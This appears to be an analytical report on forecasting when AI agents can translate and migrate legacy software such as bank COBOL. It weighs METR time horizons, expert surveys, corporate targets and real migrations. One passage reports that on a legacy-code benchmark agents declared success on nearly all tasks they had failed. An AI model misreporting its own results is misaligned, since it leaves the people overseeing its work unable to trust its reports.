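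These dates are very rough. A person may translate more than 89 lines of COBOL in an hour because the language is wordy, but the bank's translators may not know their code as well as Bun's engineers knew theirs, which would slow them down. The 99% date is the least reliable because it uses a part of the curve that METR doesn't try to measure. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. If the curve does hold there, a model with a 27-hour horizon has a 99% horizon of about five minutes.

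METR's measurements of how long tasks take humans apply better to migration than to most other work. Its contractors know nothing about a task in advance, so METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project would often be much faster. But at a bank whose COBOL programmers have retired, new hires and freelancers may be the realistic alternative to AI.

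### When the hours overstate or understate the difficulty

The time a translation takes a person doesn't reflect how much AI gains from being able to check its work against the old program. A person translating the interest program spends much of the time working out what the old code does in unusual cases, while an agent can run it to find out. A translation that takes a person 34 hours should therefore be easier for AI than a typical 34-hour programming task, provided the original still runs.

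Retrying a task helps less than it would if each attempt were independent. If a model had an independent 50% chance on every attempt and a perfect check could identify the successes, five attempts would succeed 97% of the time. But Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI attempted the same task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. METR's usual curve, which treats attempts as independent, predicts about 60%. In a similar example from METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts could solve the mixed third but would leave a third of the tasks unsolved. Agents that see which outputs were wrong should do better than agents that just start over.

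Silent errors work in the other direction. In METR's tests, a program detects each failure, and the failure has no consequences. On Legacy-Bench, the benchmark of tasks in old languages, agents treated the task as solved in 97% of the cases they failed. A time horizon is based on how often a model succeeds, not on how often it detects its own failures. If 45% of the bank's 112,500 programs are translated correctly and the agent reports success on nearly all 112,500, someone has to check every program. Checking takes little human time for batch programs with good recorded data, but for transactional programs it could easily take more than the translation.

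The bank also needs the programs to work together. Splitting the job into 34-hour pieces leaves out shared data files, the nightly schedule and the calls between programs. Some errors appear only when everything runs together, and fixing them is the kind of long, connected debugging that METR means by a long task. The longest piece that nobody can split therefore predicts the date better than the total hours or the average program does. That piece might be a week of work in a well-structured system, but it could be several months of work in COBOL where hundreds of programs read and change the same records.

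### Work that no program can grade

METR's tasks mostly have clear instructions and automatic scoring. In follow-up work, METR found that AI agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by an algorithm. Mistral's first Fortran translation shows why, since it would have passed an automatic test but nobody would have wanted to maintain it.

METR's November report included more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

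Naam (2026), an author and investor, makes the strongest case that time horizons are misleading, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He used data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs on their employees' real tasks. At 80% success, he estimates a horizon of about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment. Estimates for the same models based on METR's data are 41 and 33 times as long.

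A constant gap of that size would delay a forecast by about a year and a half. Naam argues that it is growing, which would make the delay longer still. The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Naam discusses. METR hadn't measured these models on its old suite, so the long estimates are themselves extrapolations from a general capability index. Some of the employees' tasks may also have been impossible. Still, an error large enough to explain a factor of 33 seems unlikely, and there is other evidence of a gap. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

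Translating a batch program until its output matches the recorded files is about as easy to check as any task METR tests, so the 27-hour figure is a reasonable guide for that work. But designing a maintainable Java system, or deciding whether a one-cent difference matters to the business, is closer to what Naam describes. A forecaster who applies METR's trend to a whole migration project will therefore probably get a date that is too early.

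### Does length measure difficulty at all?

All of these projections assume that longer tasks are harder for AI. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that this is barely true for much ordinary work. The researchers collected about 12,000 examples of tasks from a US government list of occupations and had 41 models attempt them, with five models assigned to each example. People with experience in the job rated each result from 1 to 9. Sixty percent of the results scored 7 or more, meaning that a manager would accept them without edits.

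Making a task ten times as long lowered success by only about 6.6 percentage points. On METR's software tasks the drop is far larger. The table starts from a task length at which AI succeeds 60% of the time, and uses the *β* of Mythos Preview for METR:

| Task length | Success on METR's tasks | Success on Mertens and colleagues' tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting length | 60% | 60% |
| Twice as long | 46% | 58% |
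| Ten times as long | 19% | 53% |

Mertens and colleagues found that AI improves gradually on short and long tasks alike, the pattern called "rising tides" in their paper's title. The title's other phrase, "crashing waves", means that AI suddenly masters one length of task after another, as METR's steep curve suggests. In about half of the occupational groups that Mertens and colleagues studied, task length made no statistically significant difference.

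The study's doubling time was 2.7 months, faster than METR's, but it means little because the curve is so flat that each doubling corresponded to only about two percentage points of success. The projected success rate is much more useful to a forecaster than the horizon. The study projects that by 2030 models will complete 88% to 97% of such tasks at a minimally sufficient level.

Defenders of time horizons can reply that these were text tasks, not software projects, though most took people between one and ten hours. Other differences are more convincing. The researchers had GPT-4 screen out tasks on which AI would save little time, which probably removed many that AI would fail. Workers estimated the task lengths, and errors in those estimates make the curve look flatter than it is. A person reading a long report can also miss a mistake that a hidden test would catch.

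Mertens and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both sets of results. In one version of their model, the slope depends on how many steps rely on earlier steps being right. A ten-page report may take ten times as long as a one-page report without having ten times as many dependent steps. In a program, by contrast, one wrong field declaration can cause errors in everything that reads the field.

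In code translation, success can fall steeply or gradually as programs get larger, depending on how a team divides the work. In RepoMod-Bench, where each agent had to translate a whole program, the average pass rate fell from 91% on the smallest programs to 15% on the largest, which looks like METR's steep curve. When a harness translates a program function by function and tests each step, mistakes have less chance to build on each other, so the curve should be flatter. Better harnesses could then make large migrations feasible even if the models' own time horizons stopped growing.

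Even within METR's suite, a doubling of the time horizon doesn't always reflect the same amount of improvement. Nguyen and Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do, so nobody can establish from such a chart that AI itself is improving exponentially. This is a fair objection to claims about intelligence in general, but it matters less to a bank that needs to know when AI can do 34-hour translations.

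The bank's larger problem is that METR's horizon isn't for migration tasks. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for COBOL translation is a tenth of METR's, every date above becomes 12 months later at the current pace, or 23 months later if horizons double every seven months. Someone could measure the COBOL horizon directly by timing programmers on a few dozen translations of different lengths and giving agents the same translations.

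## Surveys, expert predictions and company targets

Forecasters can ask experts for a date when nobody has measured a trend, as with COBOL translation. The largest such survey is Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In October 2023 they asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks.

### How a survey produces a date

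Each researcher answered questions about four of the tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates. Respondents estimated when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to. They had to ignore whether any lab would choose to. This is a loose version of the capability milestone, because a task can count as feasible before any AI has done it. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) set a stricter condition in *Forecasting AI Progress* by asking when someone would have achieved a milestone and made it public.

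Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how many years it would take for the chance of an event to reach fixed levels of 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half how likely the event was within fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50.

The two versions produce different dates, although they should produce the same ones. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points this out for a question about AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people. The median researcher given fixed probabilities expected an even chance of this in 20 years, while the median researcher given fixed years put the chance within 20 years at only 30%. After Grace and colleagues processed all the answers, the even-chance date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. If a migration question showed the same effect, one wording could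 give 2030 and the other 2034. Nobody knows which wording is more accurate, so the survey gives them equal weight.

To combine the answers, the researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, then take the mean of the curves' probabilities for each year. The curve, a gamma distribution, has only two adjustable numbers and often can't pass through all three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski found that such errors hardly change the overall result, but that the kind of average matters a lot. For example, if three respondents put the chance that AI can migrate a bank's COBOL by 2030 at 5%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%.

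Grace and colleagues published two dates by which AI has a 50% chance of outperforming people at everything, 2047 and 2116, based on two versions of the survey question. Adamczewski merged the answers to both versions, used medians and got 2073. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, so 2073 isn't a correction of the other dates. Any single year quoted from this survey depends on a series of choices about how to process the data.

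### Programming tasks and their dates

None of the 39 tasks is code translation or migration, and the best-known questions on forecasting platforms such as Metaculus are about general AI instead. A platform could easily ask forecasters when AI, given a 25,000-line COBOL batch program and a year of its recorded inputs and outputs, will produce a Java version that passes every hidden test without further human help.

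The survey tasks closest to code translation and migration are a few about writing and repairing code. Some of them date from the first survey in the series, which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later compared that survey's predicted dates with what happened.

| Task | Survey | Even chance | Since then |
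|---|---|---|---|
| Learn to sort lists much longer than any in training | 2016 | 2021 | Achieved in 2022, according to Asterisk |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting algorithm, from a specification and examples | 2016 | 2026 | Achieved in 2021, according to Asterisk |
| Build a website that handles payments | 2023 | By 2028 | Almost certainly feasible, since agents now complete much larger projects |
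| Download an open language model and fine-tune it | 2023 | By 2028 | Almost certainly feasible, since AI now completes machine-learning tasks that take people many hours |
| Find and patch a security flaw in a widely used open-source project | 2023 | By 2033 | Probably feasible, since Claude found and repaired bugs in open-source libraries in 2026 |
| Replicate a study from a leading machine-learning conference | 2023 | 2035 | Unclear, but 2035 looks too late |

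The entries for the 2023 tasks are judgements, because the survey has no procedure for deciding when AI has completed a task. For example, AI has to build a working payment website without any human input after the specification, whereas an engineer supervised the agents that rewrote Bun. Still, labs have a year to prepare under the feasibility question, and it is very likely that at least one of them could build the website.

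The researchers were mostly too cautious about these tasks, but they were too optimistic about others in the 2016 survey. They expected AI to beat the best StarCraft and Angry Birds players by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021. None of this had happened when Asterisk made its comparison.

In the 2025 journal version of the later survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 task forecasts they could compare had moved later since 2016. The 2016 dates may have been too early, but part of the shift may also come from the survey's design. The researchers kept asking about every old task, including any that AI had already done, and respondents answered in years from the present. Someone who thought in 2023 that AI had been writing simple Python since 2021 could not give that date.

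The survey is also old. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), still called it the most recent large expert survey. Its respondents answered before coding agents could do much useful work, so its dates are a poor guide to when AI will be able to migrate software, even if a payment website is a fair stand-in for a migration project.

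### Single tasks, whole jobs and general AI

The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 comes from asking about tasks in one version of the question and occupations in the other. The 2047 date is for when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the 2116 date is for when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close. They were also far apart in the 2016 survey, at 45 years for all tasks and 120 for all jobs.

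Part of the reason may be that respondents had just been thinking about particular jobs. Before the question on all occupations, they estimated when AI would automate the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that AI would automate late. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* similarly reports that people gave much later dates after thinking about particular jobs. In 2023, the jobs they named were most often in computer and mathematical work, which includes their own.

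Some respondents may also have predicted when AI would be used instead of when it would be capable, even though both versions of the question told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". Experts on forecasting have made a similar mistake. Sarma and colleagues describe the occupations question as requiring economic deployment, which its wording rules out.

The same people could give very different dates for "AI can translate this COBOL program" and "AI can do the job of a mainframe migration engineer". Some of that gap would be justified, because the engineer also plans the switch-over and asks the business which differences between the old and new systems matter. A survey should ask about those tasks separately to show how much of the gap is justified.

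The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer panel's forecasts for an even broader milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

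These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, or strictly speaking that most of the panel will agree by then that it has. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%. To find the date by which the overall chance reaches 50%, one has to look further along the experts' curve:

```
0.80 × F = 0.50
F        = 0.625
```

Here *F* is the chance that AGI has arrived by a given year, assuming it arrives this century. The experts' medians put *F* at 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so it reaches 62.5% around 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the assumption that AGI arrives this century, which makes the date about seven years earlier.

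Neither date is a forecast for code migration. AI that met this definition could do nearly all of a migration team's work, apart from anything physical. But it would also have to outdo excellent lawyers, managers and novelists, and a bank doesn't need AI that can do that to migrate its software. The panel's answer is therefore at best an upper bound on the date of the capability milestone.

### Forecasts that have met their results

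Forecasts of METR's time horizons are closer to the subject, and some can already be checked. On January 14, 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted what the longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The uncertainty was huge, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once in six attempts. Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The main mistake, in Cotra's view, was relying on the average pace since 2019 instead of the pace of the previous year. The choice makes a large difference over twelve months:

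```
Doubling every 7 months:    5 × 2^(12/7)   ≈ 16 hours
Doubling every 3.5 months:  5 × 2^(12/3.5) ≈ 54 hours
```

The second forecast, 100 hours, now looks too high. METR's November report gives at most 27 hours for public models, close to the 24 hours that Cotra had abandoned, but METR measured this on new and harder tasks. On the older suite, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 17.4 hours in April, and a doubling every 129 days would take its successors to about 70 hours by the end of December. So the first forecast was about right on the new tasks and probably much too low on the older ones, while the second is too high on both. Cotra's advice to use the recent trend still seems sound, but forecasters shouldn't add a further jump when the latest result is surprising.

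Cotra also made an exception for extremely well-specified software jobs. In February, agents were already completing some that would take a person weeks or months, such as porting a large game, and Cotra put their horizon on such work at more than a hundred hours. Translating a program that still runs is about as well specified as software work gets, so AI may be able to translate batch COBOL earlier than METR's general trend implies.

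The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was also too cautious. Between April 20 and May 11, it predicted the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. Most of the increase the panel expected over eight months had happened in less than three weeks.

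Their longer forecast looks worse. The median expert gave an even chance that AI would reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2030. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings. Reaching eight hours in mid-2030 would mean one doubling about every 21 months, compared with about every four months recently. The superforecasters chose 2028, which would still require a marked slowdown. If the best models of November 2026 can do 4.8-hour tasks with 80% success, as the ratio for Mythos Preview suggests, AI could reach eight hours in early 2027.

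Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of change. In 2025 they expected more progress on SWE-bench Verified than there was and, according to the AI Futures Project, overestimated how much the public would care about AI. In 2002, more than a quarter of the managers in Carr and Kizior's survey expected to be rid of COBOL within ten years, but twenty years later companies still had a lot of it.

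These cases suggest that people have recently been too cautious about what AI can do with software and too optimistic about how quickly organisations get rid of old systems. AI companies' revenue is a partial exception, because customers started paying for AI much faster than forecasters expected. There are also few cases, and the forecasters who were wrong get more attention. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Until more forecasts resolve, nobody can calculate how many years to add to or subtract from an expert's date.

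### Microsoft's million lines a month

Some of the most quoted dates for code translation are targets. On December 20, 2025, the Microsoft engineer Galen Hunt advertised a job on a team meant to eliminate all of Microsoft's C and C++ code by 2030. The team planned to combine AI agents with algorithms that map the connections in a huge codebase. Its guiding goal was "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". Hunt said the core of the system was already running, but on problems such as understanding code.

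Many readers took this to mean that AI would rewrite Windows in Rust. Four days later Hunt added that it would not. He said the team's project was research to make migration between languages possible, and the advertisement was meant to attract engineers, not to announce a strategy.

Arie van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, admires the ambition but calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernize millions of lines in months. Van Deursen, a professor of software engineering, is less worried about Microsoft than about board members in government and finance, who might put off work on their old systems and wait for such an engineer to appear. The post recommends that they start on five things now:

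- separate the parts of the system so that a team can replace them one at a time
- make sure that enough people understand what the system is supposed to do
- make the old code more uniform
- use the old system to generate tests for all important business logic
- prepare to run old and new versions of a component side by side and compare the results

None of these steps translates any code. Van Deursen expects AI to help with some of them, but thinks each will still take a lot of money and effort.

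The Bun rewrite tested part of this argument five months later. One engineer and a large number of agents translated 535,496 lines in 11 days:

```
535,496 / 11 × 30 ≈ 1.46 million lines a month
```

So the speed in Hunt's slogan is possible, at least for translating a project with superb tests, and the slogan now seems much less absurd than it did in December 2025. But Bun already had most of what van Deursen recommends, including tests that ran on both versions and people who knew the code. Putting the new version into use also took weeks longer than translating it.

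Van Deursen estimates that Microsoft has a billion lines of C and C++. At a million lines per engineer per month, 21 engineers, a tiny part of Microsoft's workforce, could translate all of it in four years. But a billion lines is also about 1,900 projects of Bun's size, and each would need good tests and someone who understands the code. That second calculation is a better guide to whether 2030 is realistic. Van Deursen's warning is still right for a pension agency with no tests and two remaining COBOL programmers, because with faster translation it would mainly reach its testing problem sooner.

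### DARPA's aim for C to Rust

In 2024, the US defence research agency DARPA began TRACTOR ("Translating All C to Rust"), a programme to automate the translation of old C code into Rust and so remove C's memory errors. DARPA set a goal for quality instead of speed, aiming for Rust that matches the quality and style of a skilled Rust programmer's code.

This is much harder than preserving a program's output, which C2Rust already does for many programs. ORBIT and ENCRUST produce less `unsafe` code than C2Rust, and ORBIT nearly eliminated it in small programs. But neither result measures style, which human reviewers or a very good substitute would have to judge. A forecast of when TRACTOR's aim will be met therefore has to specify the size of the programs and who judges the Rust.

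### Why a target is not a forecast

A target is something to aim for, whereas a forecast gives the chance that something will happen, and a forecaster should be as concerned about being too optimistic as too pessimistic. Suppose Hunt privately thought there was a 10% chance of removing all of Microsoft's C and C++ by 2030. The advertisement would still make sense, because an ambitious goal attracts good engineers and removing even a third of the code would be valuable. But readers would be badly mistaken to treat 2030 as the most likely completion date.

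Targets are also hard to check as forecasts, because they tend to be vague about what would count as success and the person who sets one can change it at any time. "By 2030" could mean by the first day of that year or the last, and a company can eliminate C code by translating it, retiring the product or selling the division that owns it. Hunt's target changed in four days from eliminating every line of C and C++ at Microsoft to a research project.

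Cisco's plan to replace nearly all of its legacy code within two years is also a target in this sense, but its clear deadline makes it easier to check. Predictions from companies that sell migration work are often harder to check. When IBM's chief scientist said in 2023 that an AI assistant could make modernization "up to" ten times faster, a single very fast project would have proved the claim right, however many others were slow. Consultancies win customers by promising that AI will make a migration fast, and they earn more if the customer also believes the work is too difficult to do without them. A prediction from such a company deserves more weight if it names a probability and a date, or if the company agrees to a fixed price and loses money when the work takes longer.

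Targets do help forecasters predict where money and people are likely to go. If Microsoft hires engineers to build migration tools, the tools will probably improve sooner. To use that information, a forecaster can estimate what share of a company's C code will be gone by the end of 2030 if the project keeps its funding, and what share if it doesn't. The difference is the forecaster's estimate of the target's effect.

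## Why finished migrations lag behind capable tools

Suppose an AI system translates the interest program into Java tomorrow and the new version passes every test. The bank will still calculate interest with the COBOL version that night, and probably for many months afterwards. The bank has a lot of other work to do before it can switch, and benchmarks measure almost none of that work.

### The work that remains

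| Work | For the interest program | What tends to set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Data conversion | Move decades of account records to a new format, including records that break today's rules | Finding the odd records and someone who can explain them |
| Interfaces | Reconnect the statement-printing program and everything else that reads the account file | The slowest neighbouring team or supplier |
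| Performance | Finish the nightly run before the branches open | Tests at full load on the new machines |
| Security review | Rebuild the rules on who may see balances or change rates | The reviewers' time, and repairs to what they find |
| Regulatory approval | Convince the supervisor that the bank can run the new system and recover from a failure | The supervisor's questions and timetable |
| Staff training | Teach the night shift to restart a failed run | A working system to practise on |
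| Switch-over | Move the live accounts, with a way back if something breaks | The few weekends a year when a bank can risk it |

AI agents can help with most of this by writing conversion scripts, finding the programs that read a file and drafting a manual for the night shift. But the pace often depends on other people's decisions and on fixed dates, which stay the same even if the Java code is ready early. Some countries don't require a bank to get formal approval for a new system, but supervisors can still fine the bank if the system fails.

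A bank that leaves the mainframe also has to replace the software around the program. Thomas (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, lists IBM products that handle live transactions, databases, access control and messages between programs. Thomas, who runs IBM's software business, also credits the mainframe with up to "eight nines" of availability, or 99.999999%:

```
0.00000001 × 31.5 million seconds a year ≈ 0.3 seconds of downtime
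```

Few banks need anything close to that. But each bank has to decide how much downtime it can accept, build a system that stays within that limit, and test it by making parts of it fail.

Good figures for how a migration's effort divides among these activities are hard to find, and neither Anthropic nor Thomas gives percentages. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) attributes most of the effort to exploring and analysing the old code. Thomas says the real work is redesigning the data, replacing the software that runs the programs and keeping transactions intact.

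### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, who designed mainframes at IBM, argued that making one part of a computation faster helps only as much as that part's share of the total allows. The same arithmetic applies to projects. If translation is a share *s* of the work and AI makes it *k* times faster, the whole project speeds up by:

```
speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)
```

The table applies this to a 40-month project in which translation takes 30% of the time, testing 40% and everything else 30%. These shares are illustrative, not measured.

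| What AI changes | Length of the project | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 months | 1.00 |
| Translation becomes 10 times faster | 29.2 months | 1.37 |
| Translation takes no time at all | 28 months | 1.43 |
| Testing also becomes 4 times faster | 16 months | 2.50 |
| Everything else also becomes twice as fast | 10 months | 4.00 |

Once translation is ten times faster, making it instant would save only another 1.2 months. So if current models already make translation that fast, better models will shorten the project mainly by helping with testing and the other work.

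The formula is also useful for checking claims. The speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − *s*), so a claimed speedup implies a minimum share of the work that AI must have affected:

```
s ≥ 1 − 1/speedup
```

For example, PYMNTS reports that Brazil's largest bank cut migration time for its mainframe batch systems by up to 70% and delivered projects up to 3.3 times faster. These may well be the same result, since a 70% cut in time is a 3.3-fold speedup. If the figure covers whole projects, AI must have affected at least 70% of the work, far more than translation accounts for. That is possible, because the bank also used AI to extract business rules, and batch systems are easier to test. Or the figure may leave out later stages, such as the switch-over. Fiserv's 1.7-fold speedup, from 29 months to 17, is easier to believe because it requires AI to have affected only 41% of the work.

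Real projects don't follow the formula exactly, because activities overlap. If one team translates code for 12 months while another converts data for 15, faster translation doesn't shorten the project. Faster translation can also change how people organize the work. A bank that needs a year to translate a system has to freeze changes to the old code or make every change twice. If agents can translate it in two weeks, the bank can keep changing the COBOL and retranslate the latest version shortly before the switch. That removes some work from the "everything else" row, which is fixed in the formula.

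### Anthropic against IBM

The disagreement about which part of a migration takes the most work became public on February 23, 2026. Anthropic argued that COBOL projects had stalled because understanding the old code cost more than rewriting it, and that Claude Code could now do much of the analysis, so teams could modernize "in quarters instead of years". IBM's shares fell 13% that day, their largest one-day loss since October 2000 (Vlastelica, 2026, *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization*). Thomas replied the same day that translating code is different from modernizing a platform.

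Both companies had a business interest to protect. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and IBM sells mainframes, mainframe software and its own AI assistant for COBOL.

Anthropic's claim about analysis is plausible, and some of the support comes from IBM. Thomas cites a social insurance agency that used IBM's assistant to find unnecessary COBOL code in about 30 minutes instead of 8 hours. The errors in Swimm's test of Claude Code showed that such analysis still needs checking, but it is clearly much faster than before.

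The claim of "quarters instead of years" is harder to defend. A project that takes three quarters instead of three years is four times as fast, so AI would have to affect at least 75% of the work. Anthropic's post doesn't describe any finished migration that achieved this. It also leaves many tasks to people, including designing the new system, ordering the work and deciding whether the tests are sufficient. The post barely covers data conversion and omits the night of the switch to the new system.

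IBM's reply is right about the later work but partly rebuts a claim Anthropic didn't make. Most of Anthropic's post is about understanding the old system, not translating it, and the plan it recommends includes integration and running old and new code side by side. Thomas estimates that about 40% of COBOL runs on Windows, Linux and other systems instead of mainframes, so IBM's strongest argument, that the mainframe is hard to replace, doesn't apply to that code. For the other 60%, the argument shows that leaving the mainframe is difficult, but not that staying is worth the price.

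Anthropic is probably right that AI makes the early stages of a migration much cheaper, and IBM is probably right that the later stages will then determine when most mainframe projects finish. Neither company has published data showing how large the later stages are.

### What IBM's customers have done since

IBM's shares recovered quickly. They closed at $223.35 on the day of the fall, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s COBOL Bet Shakes Mainframe Economics*, which implies about $257 the day before. By July 7 they were above $306. A week later they fell 25% when IBM warned of weak results, and this time the mainframe business really was weak. Second-quarter mainframe sales fell 42% from a year earlier, and revenue from the related transaction software fell 9%, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM cuts outlook as software and mainframe weakness weighs on results* (2026).

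In *Arvind Krishna's Letter to IBM Investors*, Krishna (2026) blamed customers who had rushed to buy servers, storage and memory before prices rose, and had put off large mainframe deals. The comparison was also difficult because IBM had launched a new mainframe, the z17, a year earlier. Neither reason involves COBOL translation. As IBM's chief executive, Krishna had a strong incentive to call the problem temporary, but an outside analyst, Holger Mueller of Constellation Research, gave Fortune (2026) a similar account.

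The next quarter's results mostly support them. In July, IBM said that a third of the delayed business had already closed (Millward, 2026, *IBM CEO Krishna*). IBM (2026) reported that by the third quarter transaction software was up 9% on the year, although mainframe sales were still down 20%. Hardware sales rise and fall with each new model, but customers usually buy the transaction software through long-term agreements, which a bank about to leave the mainframe would be less likely to sign.

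The most useful figure for a replacement forecast comes from Krishna's letter, which reports that customers with 85% of IBM's installed mainframe capacity were keeping that capacity steady or increasing it. Customers with roughly 15% were therefore reducing it. The letter gives no earlier figure for comparison, so nobody outside IBM can tell whether AI has raised that share.

IBM's finance chief, James Kavanaugh, said in July that the company saw "no evidence of clients moving off the mainframe". But there would be little evidence yet even if Anthropic is right, because a bank that decided to leave in March 2026 would still have been running everything on its mainframe in July, and might have bought extra capacity to test the new system against the old one. Installed capacity in 2028 or 2029 will be a much better test.

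Data on how many migrations use AI are even scarcer. Wheatley (2026) reports in *IBM tops expectations as it struggles to bounce back from Q2 mainframe* that AI now accounts for around 30% of IBM's consulting revenue. That figure shows that large companies pay for AI projects, but it covers every kind of work, from customer service to programming.

### A bank that switched too early

A migration can go wrong after the programming is done, as happened at the British bank TSB. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers from the systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform from its owner at the time, the Spanish bank Sabadell. The data transferred successfully, but the platform then failed in branches, on the phone, online and in the app, according to Morgan Lewis (2022). TSB had 5.2 million customers, and problems continued until December.

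As many as 1.9 million people lost access to their online accounts, in some cases for weeks, and criminals used the confusion to defraud customers. Lunn (2019), in *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown*, puts the cost to TSB at £330 million. In 2022, the Bank of England announced that two regulators had fined TSB £29.75 million and £18.9 million, bringing the total to about £379 million.

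The law firm Slaughter and May, which TSB hired to investigate, found that the bank had gone live with a system that was "neither stable nor complete", Credit Strategy reported. The firm also concluded that Sabis, which operated the platform, wasn't ready to do so. A better code translator might have helped complete the system, but it wouldn't have prepared Sabis to run it or made the board ask harder questions. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *FINAL NOTICE* (2022) dates the breaches of its rules from December 2015, more than two years before the bank switched systems.

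Other banks learned from this that waiting can be cheap. Suppose that another year of testing and mainframe fees costs a bank £30 million, and that a failed switch would cost as much as TSB's:

```
30 / 379 ≈ 8%
```

The extra year pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such a failure by more than eight percentage points. The managers who approve the switch also have personal reasons to wait. The regulator fined TSB's former technology chief, Carlos Abarca, about £82,000 over the assurance to the board that the supplier was ready. According to the Bank of England, the fine would have been £116,600 without a 30% discount for settling.

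Careful switch-overs are deliberately slow. IBM described one to Computer Weekly, contrasting it with TSB's. The project team ran several trial migrations, reversed them and fixed what had gone wrong. It then opened the new platform to its own members, staff and selected groups of customers before moving everyone else. Each stage has to last long enough for problems to appear, however quickly agents can fix them.

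TSB's migration is famous because it went badly, so it can't show how often migrations fail. It also involved a new platform rather than translated code. It is better evidence of where the risk lies, and of why a bank might keep an old system running for a year after the new one seems ready.

### Twenty-four years and four attempts

US government audits come closer to a base rate, because the auditors chose the systems before anyone knew how the projects would turn out. In June 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, named the ten federal legacy systems most in need of modernization. According to GAO's *INFORMATION TECHNOLOGY* (2023), they cost about $337 million a year to run and maintain. GAO's *INFORMATION TECHNOLOGY* (2025) reports that agencies had finished three of the ten modernizations by February 2025. The three belonged to the Small Business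 Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Defense, according to FedScoop.

If each project has the same chance of finishing every year, the rate is easy to estimate:

```
chance of finishing per year = 1 − 0.7^(1/5.7)      ≈ 6%
time until half are finished = ln(0.5) / ln(0.94)   ≈ 11 years
```

Ten systems are too few for a precise estimate, and the true figure could range from about four years to more than fifty. The agencies were more optimistic than the formula, expecting to finish four of the remaining seven systems within a few years and two in five years or more. The last had no date. GAO also picked the hardest cases, so ordinary systems should take less time. The US Air Force's move from COBOL to Java, for example, took three years.

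In 2025 GAO made a new list of 11 systems. Their median age was 41 years, the oldest was 60, and four had already appeared in the 2019 review. Two had no modernization plan, and six of the nine existing plans lacked a full schedule, description of the work or account of what would happen to the old system. GAO lists planned completion dates from September 2026 to 2031. AI could help an agency write a plan, but it can't speed up a modernization the agency hasn't decided to begin.

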